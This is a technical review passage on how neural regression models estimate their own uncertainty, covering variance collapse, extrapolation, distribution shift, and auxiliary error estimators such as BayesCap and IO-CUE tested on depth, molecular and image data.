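Held-out labelled examples can correct the scale of the predicted variances. If one factor c multiplies all the variances, the loss on those examples is smallest when c equals the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance. In the example, c is 1²/0.1² = 100. Jordahn and colleagues trained mean-variance networks on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data. The variances collapsed to almost zero without this kind of correction, but several existing training methods performed strongly once it was applied. Their own method freezes a network that predicts only means, then uses its internal features to fit a variance to held-out examples. For one molecular property, this method beat networks trained to predict the mean and variance together,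 using 200 held-out examples.

Training the mean and variance together can also make the mean less accurate. The gradient of the loss with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so a large variance weakens the correction. Suppose one training point has an error of 1 and a predicted variance of 1, while another has an error of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001. The gradients are 1 and 100, so the well-fitted point has a hundred times more influence on the update, whereas under plain squared-error training it would have a hundred times less. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, describe a feedback loop that can follow, in which the network keeps refining the easy regions, its variance there keeps falling, and the hard regions have less and less influence on training.

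Seitzer and colleagues showed this on a sine curve with very little noise, a standard deviation of 0.01 against an amplitude of 0.4. After ten million updates, the network had still not fitted part of the curve, although squared-error training fitted all of it within 100,000. In the part it had not fitted, the network had adjusted its variance to match its errors. The variance was therefore about right as an estimate of error but far too high as an estimate of noise, which made a learnable part of the curve look unpredictable. In a dataset of sliding objects, the points with this problem were the most important ones, where the objects interacted physically.

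Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by σ raised to the power 2β, and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. With β = 0 the loss is unchanged, and with β = 1 the predicted mean is trained exactly as it would be with squared error. They found β = 0.5 generally gave the best compromise.

It is unclear how often this failure occurs in practice. Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not see it when they trained until the mean stopped improving, and they suspect that other researchers stopped too early because they were monitoring the likelihood. Stopping too early may explain some of the reports from larger datasets, but it can't explain the sine curve, which models failed to fit even after ten million updates and with different optimisers and architectures.

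### Beyond the training data

The loss is a sum over training examples, so two networks that give the same outputs at every training input have the same loss, however much their variances differ elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser, none of which carry information about errors on unseen inputs.

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) recommends that networks predict log σ² instead of σ², because this avoids division by zero and turns any output into a valid variance. A one-dimensional example shows how much the predicted variance can change outside the training range. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, the noise shrinks as x grows, and the network correctly learns a log variance with slope −2. Over the training range, the variance falls by a factor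 of e², or about 7. If the line continues to x = 5, the variance there is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times smaller than at x = 0. If the noise had instead grown with slope +2, the variance at x = 5 would be about 22,000 times larger than at x = 0.

If the standard deviation at x = 0 is 1 metre, the two networks predict standard deviations of 7 millimetres and 148 metres at x = 5. Both may be perfectly calibrated on the training range, and x = 5 is equally far from the data for both. The error at x = 5 depends on how well the mean extrapolates, which the slope of the noise does not indicate.

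Straight-line continuation is realistic for many networks. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, is made up of linear pieces. Far enough along any straight path away from the data, the last piece continues forever. Other designs extrapolate differently:

- Some networks compute the variance as log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the raw output. If z rises along a straight line, the variance grows only linearly, but if z falls, the variance still shrinks exponentially.
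- Decision trees divide the inputs at thresholds, so beyond the last threshold their predicted variance stays constant, even if the errors keep growing.

A photograph can differ from the training photographs in many ways, and the variance may rise with some of these differences and fall with others. This would fit the results of Hornauer and colleagues. Their depth network predicted lower variances on synthetic streets when trained on real ones, and higher variances outdoors when trained indoors.

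Jordahn and colleagues point out that classifiers have a partial safeguard that mean-variance networks lack. If a classifier's probability for one of two classes moves smoothly from near 0 to near 1, it has to pass through 0.5, so some inputs between the classes get uncertain answers. But a depth network's mean can move smoothly from 5 metres to 20 while its variance stays tiny.

### Tests on unfamiliar images

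In an early test, Kendall and Gal trained a network to predict depth on Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs with laser-measured depths, and ran it on NYUv2, which shows indoor rooms. Besides the predicted variance, they measured a disagreement term with *Monte Carlo dropout*. This term is how much the predicted means vary over 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off.

| Training data | Test data | Predicted variance | Disagreement between runs |
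|---|---|---|---|
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |

On the indoor photographs, the average predicted variance fell by 5% for the network trained on the full dataset and by 23% for the one trained on a quarter of it. The disagreement rose by 75% and 94%. Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty doesn't increase on data unlike the training data. (Their depth networks used a version of the loss with absolute instead of squared errors, but the argument about missing data applies to it as well.)

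The paper gives no error figures for the indoor photographs, so the experiment shows that the predicted variance did not rise when the scene changed, but not whether the errors grew. Some of the fall in variance may even have been appropriate, because the paper reports higher variances for distant surfaces, reflective surfaces and the edges of objects, and rooms contain few distant surfaces. A variance that mainly follows distance would fall when a network trained on outdoor scenes is used indoors and rise when one trained on indoor scenes is used outdoors, regardless of the network's errors.

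Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) measured errors in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*. They assembled 12 datasets of small images, where the task was to predict one number per image, such as the number of cells in a microscope image or the volume of a heart chamber. Two of the synthetic datasets had no shift between training and test images. The methods they tested included a mean-variance network, an ensemble of five such networks, and *conformal prediction*, which in its basic form gives every image an interval of the same width. They adjusted each method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of the true values on validation images, which came from the same distribution as the training images.

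On the two datasets without a shift, all the methods also covered close to 90% of the test images. None of them reached 90% on any of the six real-world datasets. Coverage was 82–89% for brain scans, which were split randomly into training and test sets, and for satellite images of African countries absent from the training data. It was 60–80% for heart images, where the training images showed the chamber contracted and the test images showed it filled. Coverage was lowest for histology, at 55–70% for most methods. There, the test images of stained tissue came from different institutions than the training images, with different staining procedures. If the errors are normally distributed, they were 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as the intervals allowed for.

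On the histology images, conformal prediction, whose intervals were all the same width, clearly had the best coverage. Methods whose intervals varied in width, including those based on a predicted variance, did worse. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why.

The Cells-Tails dataset isolates extrapolation. Its training images contain 50 to 150 cells and its test images 1 to 200, so about half of the possible test counts lie outside the training range. The mean-variance network's intervals contained the true count for about 54% of test images, and the ensemble's for about 59%. If the test counts are evenly spread, and the mean-variance network's coverage stayed at 90% inside the training range, its intervals contained the true count for only about one in six images outside it.

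Gustafsson and colleagues then tested two ways of rejecting images. Rejecting images with high predicted variance, using a threshold that 5% of validation images exceeded, barely improved coverage on Cells-Tails. Fitting a density to the network's internal features and rejecting images from sparsely populated regions raised coverage from 54% to 89%, while keeping 54% of the images. The network's features therefore contained a clear sign that most of the extreme images were unfamiliar, but its predicted variance did not reflect this well enough to be useful for rejecting them.

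On the real datasets, most of this gain disappeared. For the heart images, the density score rejected 29% of the test images, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. These figures imply that coverage among the rejected images was about 68%, not much lower than among the accepted ones. In Cells-Tails, the unfamiliar images were almost exactly the ones with large errors, whereas the network often predicted the rejected heart images about as well as the others, and many of its failures were on images the score accepted.

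### Tests on atoms and molecules

Chemists use neural networks to predict the forces on atoms because exact calculations are slow. The training labels come from those calculations and contain no measurement noise, so any variance a network learns from them must come from its own errors. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023) compared a mean-variance network with other methods on three tasks of increasing difficulty.

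In the easiest task, the training and test examples were random snapshots from the same simulations of ten small molecules. The variance ranked the errors well, although the network predicted forces less accurately than all the other methods. Tan and colleagues suspect that the loss was harder to optimise.

For ammonia, the training set contained 78 arrangements of the atoms with energies between 0 and 5 kilocalories per mole, and the test set contained 200 arrangements with energies from 0 to 100. The mean-variance network now came last on all four measures: ranking of errors, detection of large errors, calibration, and likelihood after rescaling. An ensemble and a density fitted to internal features both ranked the errors well. The third task also required extrapolation, since the test structures of silica glass had much higher energies and forces than the training structures, but all the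 methods, including the mean-variance network, ranked the errors reasonably well.

*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found no earlier materials benchmark that tested accuracy and uncertainty together under distribution shift. It builds 1,375 prediction tasks with such shifts from six datasets.

Jordahn and colleagues tested much larger models in 2026. They fitted variances to two networks that predict molecular energies, each already trained on 100 million molecules. When they removed predictions in order of decreasing variance, the average error of the remaining ones fell almost as fast as if they had removed the largest errors first. The variance therefore ranked the errors very well, but they fitted and tested it on random halves of the same data, so this result doesn't show how it behaves under shift. In separate tests on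 smaller networks with out-of-distribution molecules, their method did about as well as jointly trained mean-variance networks, but that comparison doesn't show whether either method's variances were accurate.

### Shifts that the variance can follow

A predicted variance can rise with the error when a shift makes a difficulty from the training data more common. Suppose that 90% of a depth network's training photographs show clear streets, with an expected squared error of 1, and 10% show fog, with an expected squared error of 9. The network has learned to predict a variance of 1 for clear streets and 9 for fog. In a new city, half the photographs show fog. If fog looks the same there and leads to the same expected error, the average squared error and the average predicted variance both rise from 1.8 to 5. This works without labels from the new city because the shift changed only how often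 each condition occurs.

The variance also detects the foggy city fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.70 if ties count as half. But in a third city that never has fog, the average error and average variance both fall to 1. The AUROC for detecting that city as unfamiliar is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, even though the variance is correct for every photograph there.

A low AUROC for unfamiliarity is therefore not always a fault. Something similar may have happened in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), where the total uncertainty of an evidential network, a relative of the mean-variance network, had an AUROC of 0.452 for detecting molecules with unfamiliar core structures. The familiar molecules were hard to predict because they included groups of similar molecules with very different potencies. But this explanation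 doesn't apply to Hornauer and colleagues' depth network on synthetic streets, where the errors rose and the variances mostly fell.

When new inputs are harder than any in training, the network has to extrapolate its predicted variance. This is more likely to work if difficulty increases in a direction that the training data already covered. If errors grew as fog thickened in the training photographs, for example, the predicted variance will probably be higher still in denser fog, because the network has learned that trend. But nothing ensures that the variance will rise as fast as the errors do.

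This could be why the mean-variance network worked for silica glass but not for ammonia. The glass training data included structures that had been stretched, compressed and sheared in simulations, so the network could learn that distorted structures have larger errors. The ammonia training data included only arrangements close to the molecule's resting state. Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the glass network also had about twenty times as many training structures.

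Training doesn't teach a network to raise its predicted variance for kinds of difficulty missing from the training data. If the training photographs never show wet roads, the network hasn't learned that their reflections cause errors. Its variance on a wet road may rise because a reflection resembles something else that was difficult, such as a glass front, or fall because the road looks smooth. It may also stay the same, like a variance that depends only on x1 in the small model from the previous section.

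### Right order, wrong size

Rank correlation ignores scale, so predicted variances can rank errors correctly and still be far too small. Suppose four predicted depths are wrong by 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres, and a network reports standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 metres. The ranking is perfect, but each error is ten times the reported standard deviation, so a driver who relied on the network's intervals would be in danger.

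Multiplying the standard deviations by 10 makes them exactly right. Jordahn and colleagues found that overfitted networks often resemble this one. Their collapsed variances were often still in the correct order, so a single factor calculated from held-out data restored them. That factor is only valid for data like the held-out data. If the right factor for unfamiliar photographs is 30, intervals widened by a factor of 10 are still three times too narrow. The ranking is still perfect, and detecting that the intervals are too narrow requires labels from the shifted data.

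Haq (2026), in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, also found that variance can rank errors well under shift even when the model is severely overconfident. Haq used a different kind of network, which draws its weights at random from a distribution that depends on the input. The networks were trained on part of a sine curve and tested outside it. The rank correlation between variance and squared error stayed close to 1. The variance rose considerably, but the errors grew faster. This doesn't test a predicted variance, because the variance comes from the spread of the resulting predictions, and each prediction's own variance is fixed.

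In *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) compared the size of weather forecast errors with the size the model predicted. They used boosted decision trees that predict a mean and a variance for the temperature, on a dataset designed to contain distribution shifts. They grouped the forecasts by predicted variance, then divided the gap between each group's typical error and its typical predicted standard deviation by that standard deviation. The average result was 3.55 for a single model and 1.08 for an ensemble of ten.

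Overestimating uncertainty can add at most 1 to a group's score, so most of the single model's score must have come from underestimating it. If the model underestimated uncertainty in every group, its typical errors averaged about 4.5 times the predicted standard deviation. Lakara and colleagues report one score per model for the whole dataset, so their results don't show how much of the gap the shift caused.

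How well the predicted variance ranks errors also depends on which predictions are compared. For example, a network's errors on three familiar photographs might be 1, 2 and 3 metres, with predicted standard deviations of the same size. On three shifted photographs, the errors might be 5, 10 and 15 metres, with predicted standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The standard deviations rank the errors perfectly within each set, but an alarm set to go off above 3 metres, the highest standard deviation on the familiar photographs, would not go off for any of the shifted ones. A high rank correlation within a shifted test set therefore doesn't show that the variance can be used to detect the shift. Detecting it also requires the variance to be higher on the shifted data than on familiar data with smaller errors.

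### Training on artificial outliers

If the variance behaves arbitrarily because the loss contains no examples outside the training data, one remedy is to invent some. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, do this in four steps:

1. Train the mean in the usual way, so that the invented examples can't disturb it.
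2. Estimate how densely the training inputs fill each region of the input space.
3. Start from points in well-filled regions and move them step by step towards lower density, until they lie outside the data.
4. Train the variance on the real examples as before, and at the invented points pull it towards a level chosen in advance.

The invented points need no labels, because the chosen level takes the place of an observed error. In a small experiment, Segonne and colleagues set this level to the highest noise level in the training data. Without invented points, the predicted variance levelled off at an arbitrary value outside the data. With invented points close to the edge of the data, it rose to the chosen level and stayed there further out, so the points did not have to fill the whole space.

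In the example with slope −2, invented points just below 0 and just above 1 would make the log variance bend upwards instead of continuing to fall until the standard deviation is 7 millimetres. The procedure fits the variance after the mean, so in principle it could also add a variance to a frozen network that predicts only means.

The results on real data were mixed. Segonne and colleagues compared nine methods on 24 regression datasets, half of which had a gap in the training data that the test data filled. On the score the method is trained to optimise, the version with invented points had the best average on 21 datasets, and the same model without them had the best on 3. But that score partly rewards a variance for staying near the chosen level. The version with invented points was best on 2 datasets, and the version without them on 5, both for the likelihood of the true test labels and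 for how closely the variance matched the squared error. Segonne and colleagues acknowledge that the extra uncertainty worsens calibration, but consider this acceptable if the estimates are safer.

The method also depends on where the invented points lie. A poor density estimate can put them in places that don't matter, and Segonne and colleagues warn that users can't treat the method as a black box, because good density estimates are rarely guaranteed. For the model f = x1, training on invented points with x1 below 0 or above 10 would make the predicted variance rise when x1 leaves its training range, but not when only x2 changes. Adding points with other values of x2 could make the variance respond to that change too.

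Even well-placed points can't supply the size of the error, which in that model depends on the true coefficient of x2, because the training data don't determine that coefficient. The designer would choose the variance at x2 = 2. That variance could serve as a warning that the input is unfamiliar, but its size wouldn't indicate how wrong the prediction is.

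## Can a second network read unfamiliarity from a frozen model's outputs?

Many depth networks predict only a mean, and people who download one often can't retrain it. They can still run the frozen model on a probe set of labelled photographs, record its errors, and train an auxiliary network to estimate them. The training loss doesn't constrain these estimates on inputs unlike the probe set, a weakness they share with predicted variances. Two auxiliary networks have nevertheless detected unfamiliar images fairly well.

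### BayesCap: the outputs alone

The first, BayesCap, is an output-only estimator. Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues (2022), in *BayesCap*, built it for frozen models that produce images, such as depth maps or sharpened photographs. It takes the frozen model's output and returns three numbers for each pixel: a copy ỹ of the frozen prediction, and two parameters, α and β, that describe how the true value may be spread around it. The spread follows a generalised normal distribution. With β = 2 this is the ordinary normal distribution, and smaller values of β make very large errors more likely. The variance is

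α² · Γ(3/β) / Γ(1/β),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 1, the variance is 0.5 for β = 2 and 2 for β = 1.

For each pixel with frozen prediction ŷ and true value y, training minimises

λ(ỹ − ŷ)² + (|ỹ − y| / α)^β − log(β/α) + log Γ(1/β).

The first term keeps the copy close to the frozen prediction, and the rest is the negative log-likelihood of the true value. The weight λ starts at 10 and shrinks during training, which lets the copy's prediction move further from the frozen one. Suppose that wherever a frozen model predicts 10 metres, the true depths average 9 metres with a variance of 1. The frozen model's mean squared error is then 1 + 1² = 2. If the copy's prediction moves to 9 metres, the best variance for it is only 1, which understates the frozen model's error.

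Upadhyay and colleagues tested BayesCap on four tasks: sharpening low-resolution images, removing motion blur, filling in missing regions, and converting one type of brain scan into another. The correlation between its predicted variance and the actual error ranged from 0.32 to 0.68, compared with 0.21 to 0.52 for networks trained from scratch to predict both a mean and a variance. In one example of filling in a missing region, BayesCap's variance was very low outside that region, although it wasn't given the region's location. The frozen model's output therefore contained visible signs of which part the model had invented.

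Upadhyay and colleagues also tested BayesCap on unfamiliar images. They added it to a Monodepth2 model trained on German streets and used the average variance it predicted for each image as the OOD score. The unfamiliar images came from Indian roads and from Places365, which contains many kinds of scene. The AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a score based on distances between the frozen network's internal features. In Hornauer and colleagues' test, Monodepth2's own predicted variance had an AUROC of only 0.26, but the unfamiliar images there were synthetic streets. The 0.96 also combines results for Places365, which is easier to distinguish from German streets, with results for Indian roads. If nine in ten unfamiliar images came from Places365 and BayesCap scored all of those above the familiar images, its AUROC for Indian roads would be only 0.6. Upadhyay and colleagues show poor depth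 maps for the unfamiliar images but give no error figures, so the test measures only how well BayesCap detects unfamiliar images.

In another experiment, they added noise to the images in the sharpening task. At the highest noise level, BayesCap could no longer copy the frozen model's output well, and its calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.059. They present this as evidence that the copy has to be accurate. The result also shows that a shift in the data can make BayesCap's variances much less reliable.

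Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the output contains enough information about the input. A sharpened photograph keeps nearly all of the original, a depth map keeps the outlines of objects but loses colours and lettering, and a single number keeps almost nothing.

### IO-CUE: the input as well

Bramlage and Curio remove this restriction. Their estimator, IO-CUE (short for "input-output-conditioned uncertainty estimation"), receives the photograph x together with the frozen prediction f(x), and returns a variance g. It doesn't copy the prediction. Training minimises the loss of a mean-variance network, with g as the variance and f(x) as a mean that stays fixed. Only the weights of the auxiliary network change, so the squared errors are constants and the feedback loop that Seitzer and colleagues described can't arise. The best value of g is the expected squared error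 given x. (Bramlage and Curio call the loss convex in g. It is convex in log g, not in g itself, but there is only one minimum either way.)

The input photograph supplies information about noise that the model's output may lack. In a one-dimensional example, Bramlage and Curio found that an estimator using the input x recovered the noise level at each point, while one using only the output f(x) did not. An output-only estimator must assign the same variance to any two inputs that have the same output.

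Outputs can still contain a lot of information about noise, even when each output is a single number. On nine standard tabular datasets, IO-CUE had a better likelihood than BayesCap on six, tied on one and was worse on two, in one case by a wide margin. This would make sense if, for example, a model's errors grew steadily with the house price it predicted.

The contribution of f(x) is less obvious. The frozen model computes f(x) from x, so in principle the pair contains no more information than the photograph. But including f(x) saves the auxiliary network from having to learn how the frozen model will respond, which could matter a great deal when the probe set is small. The depth experiments can't measure this benefit because they don't include a third estimator that receives only the photograph.

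The probe set in those experiments was about 3,000 images taken from the frozen model's own training data, a tenth of the total. This is risky because models often make smaller errors on data they were trained on. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) warn in *DEUP* that an estimator fitted to such errors will generally understate uncertainty on new data. IO-CUE was still well calibrated on ordinary test images, so this frozen model had probably not memorised much of its training set.

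### A distance that ordinary data can't teach

Bramlage and Curio also offer a theoretical reason to expect that IO-CUE can detect unfamiliar inputs. Let M be the set of all outputs that the frozen model gives on in-distribution inputs. Their Proposition 1 states that two functions exist:

- g_a(x) = σ(x), the noise level at x;
- g_e(f(x)) = λ · d(f(x), M), where d is the distance from the output to the set M and λ is any positive number.

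The second function is zero for familiar inputs and grows as the output moves away from M, so it could serve as a score for unfamiliarity.

The proposition is true, but only because every set has a distance function. It would also hold for a frozen model with random weights. It doesn't connect the distance to the model's errors or show that training would find the function.

Training on in-distribution data does not favor an estimator that uses the distance from M. Every in-distribution input has an output in M, where the distance is zero, so an estimator that adds 1,000 times the distance has exactly the same loss on those inputs as one that ignores it.

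Even if an estimator computed the distance, it would miss unfamiliar inputs whose outputs look normal. For the small model f = x1, the distance is the same score as "outside the training range" in the earlier table, so it misses the same inputs.

Corollary 1 does concern training. It states that minimising the loss on "sufficiently diverse" familiar and unfamiliar data produces a variance of about

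σ(x) + λ · d(f(x), M),

with λ = 1 wherever the auxiliary network had training examples. The corollary therefore requires labelled unfamiliar examples, the very thing that is usually missing.

Even with those examples, the formula doesn't follow from the loss. As the previous section showed, the variance that minimizes the loss is the noise variance plus the squared gap between the true mean and the predicted one. If the small model's probe set included examples with x2 = 2, where every prediction is off by 6 but the distance from M is zero, the auxiliary network would learn a variance of 36. From examples with x1 = 15 and x2 = 0, where the distance is 5 but the predictions are correct, it would learn zero. Training on unfamiliar examples is useful because it teaches the network how large the errors are on those examples, but the distance from M doesn't affect what it learns.

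The theory therefore doesn't explain how an auxiliary network could detect shifts missing from its probe set. Experiments have to determine whether it detects them anyway.

### Rooms, mirrored rooms and streets

Bramlage and Curio trained a depth network on NYU Depth v2, a set of indoor scenes, and compared IO-CUE with BayesCap and an ensemble of five mean-variance networks. The first two columns of results are for ordinary NYU test images. The last column shows how well each method distinguishes horizontally mirrored NYU images from ordinary ones.

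| Method | Rank correlation with error | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | AUROC for mirrored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.40 | −1.72 | 0.97 |
| BayesCap | 0.35 | −1.17 | 0.70 |
| IO-CUE | 0.53 | −2.33 | 0.79 |

IO-CUE was best at ranking errors on familiar images, but the ensemble was far better at detecting unfamiliar ones. The rank correlations aren't entirely comparable, because IO-CUE and BayesCap estimated the errors of one frozen model, while the ensemble estimated its own errors, which were larger.

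The mirrored images are a strange test of unfamiliarity because a mirrored room should look like any other room, except for lettering and perhaps traces of the camera or of image processing. The ensemble's AUROC of 0.97 suggests that the depth networks had come to rely on some left-right asymmetry of this kind.

On ApolloScape, a dataset of street scenes, the two auxiliary networks did slightly better than on mirrored rooms but remained far behind the ensemble.

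Bramlage and Curio then retrained the auxiliary networks, this time randomly blurring the probe images and changing their colours. These changes don't alter the distances in a scene, so the original depth labels remain correct, and the frozen model's errors on the altered images provide examples of shift that need no new labels. Training on these examples made both IO-CUE and BayesCap much better at detecting mirrored rooms and streets, although the probe set contained neither.

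The improvement on mirrored rooms is more informative than the one on street photographs. Street photographs may differ from indoor ones in sharpness and colour, so a network that had learned only to detect blur and odd colours might flag them. Mirroring changes neither sharpness nor colour, so the networks must have learned something more general to detect mirrored rooms, possibly signs that the frozen model is performing poorly.

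An experiment on the size of the auxiliary network used mirrored images for training instead. When half the training images were mirrored, the AUROC for street scenes rose from 0.5 to 0.9 for the smallest network and from 0.6 to 0.99 for the largest. Mirrored rooms have little in common with streets, so this is the clearest evidence that training on one kind of shift can help an auxiliary network detect another. The other measures also improved with size, and Bramlage and Curio conclude that the auxiliary network needs to be about as complex as the frozen one.

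The starting value of 0.6 is also lower than in the main experiments, where IO-CUE used the largest network and reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on the same street scenes without any altered images. The main difference the paper describes is the length of training, which was 30,000 steps in the main experiments and 10,000 here. If that explains the gap, detection without examples of shift depends heavily on how long the network trains, which has nothing to do with streets. One would expect this when the loss doesn't constrain the result.

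Enlarging the probe set from 10% to 50% and then 100% of the training images improved the likelihood and calibration but lowered the rank correlation with error. Rank correlation ignores scale, as *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) also notes, so the likelihood can improve without the ranking improving, but this doesn't explain why the ranking got worse. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the one with the smallest probe set trained on each image ten times as often as the one with the largest.

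### Does it detect errors or artefacts?

A network that flags blurred or mirrored images might be estimating the frozen model's errors, or it might be responding to artefacts such as noise in the photograph, smeared edges in the depth map, or outlines that don't match between the two. On a new shift, an error detector would flag only changes that increased the model's errors, even if they left no visible trace, while an artefact detector would flag only changes that left visible artefacts, even if they were harmless.

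Bramlage and Curio tested whether the signal comes from the frozen model's outputs. They trained four new depth networks on NYU, each with one kind of alteration: mirroring, colour changes, blurring or conversion to grey. They altered the test images in each of these ways, ran every depth network on them, and gave IO-CUE the resulting depth maps together with the *unaltered* photographs. IO-CUE had been fitted only to unaltered images. Since the photographs it received were always unaltered, any difference in its variance had to come from the depth maps or from how well they matched the photographs.

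For all four depth networks, the AUROC was lowest for the alteration the network was trained on. For example, IO-CUE rated depth maps of blurred images as less unfamiliar if they came from the network trained on blurred images. Across all combinations of network and alteration, the AUROC tended to rise with the depth network's error. IO-CUE didn't predict the size of the errors correctly, but it tended to give higher variances in conditions where the errors were larger.

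This result favours the error explanation and rules out the possibility that IO-CUE responds only to the photograph. But IO-CUE could still be responding to artefacts in the depth maps. A network that has never been trained on blurred images will probably produce depth maps with smeared edges, and training it on such images would make the maps both sharper and more accurate. A detector of smeared edges would therefore give the same results.

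Mismatched outlines are a less likely explanation, at least for mirroring. A mirrored depth map doesn't fit the original photograph even if every distance in it is right. A mismatch detector should therefore have flagged the maps from the network trained on mirrored images too, but this is where that network's AUROC was lowest. If Bramlage and Curio mirrored the maps back before pairing them, which they don't mention, there was no such mismatch to detect. BayesCap's results also make this explanation less likely, because it improved when its probe set included altered images even though it never receives the photograph and so can't compare it with the map.

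In a second test, Bramlage and Curio added seven increasing levels of noise to the photographs and gave IO-CUE each noisy photograph with either its own depth map or the clean photograph's. The variance it predicted rose with the noise in both cases, and only slightly less with the clean depth map. They take this as confirmation that IO-CUE responds to noise in the data and doesn't rely on the output alone.

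But adding noise to the photograph does not change the accuracy of the clean depth map, so an estimate of the map's error should not have changed either. IO-CUE's variance still rose almost as much as when the prediction came from a noisy image. This is the strongest evidence for the artefact explanation. In normal use, the frozen model would also receive the noisy photograph and its errors would grow, so the rise in variance would be appropriate. The same rise would be misleading for a frozen model that handles noise well.

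The tests show that depth maps contain signs of poor performance under several alterations. But IO-CUE also reacts to a photograph's appearance when the prediction is no worse, so the tests don't establish that it detects error itself.

Comparing images at equal error would better show whether IO-CUE estimates error. NYU includes the true depths, so one could match altered and unaltered images on which the frozen model has the same average error. If IO-CUE estimates error, its AUROC for telling the matched images apart should be close to 0.5. If the AUROC stays high, the network is responding to something else about the alteration. One could also multiply every distance in a predicted depth map by 1.3. The outlines would stay sharp and in the right place, so an artefact detector would probably miss the change. Such errors matter in practice because a depth network can easily misjudge the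 scale of a scene in a new setting. As of December 2026, no replication of the IO-CUE experiments appears to have been published, with or without such controls.

### Estimators with other kinds of access

Three other methods also train a second model to judge a first one, but they give it different information. Lahlou and colleagues' direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP) estimates the first model's error from measures of how unusual an input is. Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, attach a small network to several internal layers of a frozen classifier. Yu, Franchi and colleagues (2023), in *Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression*, do something similar for regression, with a method called DIDO. All three were tested on shifts that were absent from their training:

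| Method | What the estimator receives | Shifted data used in fitting | Test | AUROC | AUROC of a comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEUP (Lahlou and colleagues) | Density of the input, variance from another model, whether the input was in the training set | Images from held-out classes | Animals and vehicles → house numbers | 0.93 | 0.93 (ensemble) |
| Dirichlet meta-model (Shen and colleagues) | Features from several layers | Noisy images, to decide when to stop training | Animals and vehicles → house numbers | 1.00 | 0.86 (classifier's own entropy) |
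| DIDO (Yu and colleagues) | Depth map and internal features | None | Streets → rooms | 0.98 | 0.62 (ensemble) |
| DIDO (Yu and colleagues) | Internal features | None | Faces → pets | 0.56 | 0.56 (ensemble) |

None of the three is an output-only estimator, so the high values don't show that a frozen model's outputs reveal unfamiliarity.

**DEUP**, by Lahlou and colleagues, estimates a model's *excess risk*, which is the model's expected loss at an input minus the lowest expected loss that any model could achieve there. For squared error, this is the squared gap between the predicted mean and the true one, or 25 − 9 = 16 in the earlier example of the foggy street. DEUP trains a second model to estimate the expected loss and subtracts an estimate of the noise, if one is available. Unlike disagreement between models, excess risk includes errors that all the models share.

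Lahlou and colleagues obtained examples of unfamiliar images without outside data by dividing the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles, into five pairs. For each pair, they trained a copy of the classifier on the other eight classes and recorded its errors on the missing two. They trained the error estimator on results from all five copies, then applied it to a classifier trained on all ten classes. Someone who has only a frozen model can't do this, because it requires training new copies.

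The estimator doesn't receive the image, and including it made the results worse. On the house numbers, the rank correlation between estimated and actual error was 0.42 with the density and variance, 0.38 when the image was added, and 0.35 with the image alone. A likely reason is that the appearance of the two missing classes reveals little about house numbers, but house numbers are unusual too. With all three inputs in the table, the correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble. DEUP also ranked errors better than the other methods on every type of image corruption that Lahlou and colleagues tested.

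The correlations for house numbers need careful interpretation because the error on these images depends only on the classifier's output. A house number belongs to none of the ten classes, so Lahlou and colleagues set the correct probability of every class to zero, which makes the error largest when the classifier is most confident. A simple formula applied to the ten output probabilities would therefore rank these errors perfectly. But on familiar images, where confident answers are usually right, the same formula would tend to rank errors in the wrong order.

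**Dirichlet meta-models.** A classifier can give the same 50/50 prediction for a coin known to be fair and a coin nobody has tossed. A *Dirichlet distribution* can distinguish the two cases because it describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. It has one positive parameter per class. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) make every split between the classes equally plausible, while (100, 100) make a split close to 50/50 almost certain. The average prediction is 50/50 in both cases, but the parameters sum to 2 in the first and 200 in the second. Shen and colleagues train a small network to predict these parameters and treat a low sum as a sign of ignorance.

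The second network trained only on the frozen classifier's own training data. Training stopped when the network was best at telling validation images with added noise from clean ones. The house-number images were still new to it, as were three other datasets, on which its AUROC ranged from 0.95 to 0.99.

Most of the improvement depended on access to the inner layers. When Shen and colleagues attached the network to the final layer only, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 1.00 to 0.91, not far above the 0.86 for the classifier's own entropy. The method was about as good as the original classifier at finding mistakes on familiar images. Both had an AUROC of 0.92 on CIFAR-10, and the new method scored slightly lower than the classifier on a similar dataset with 100 classes.

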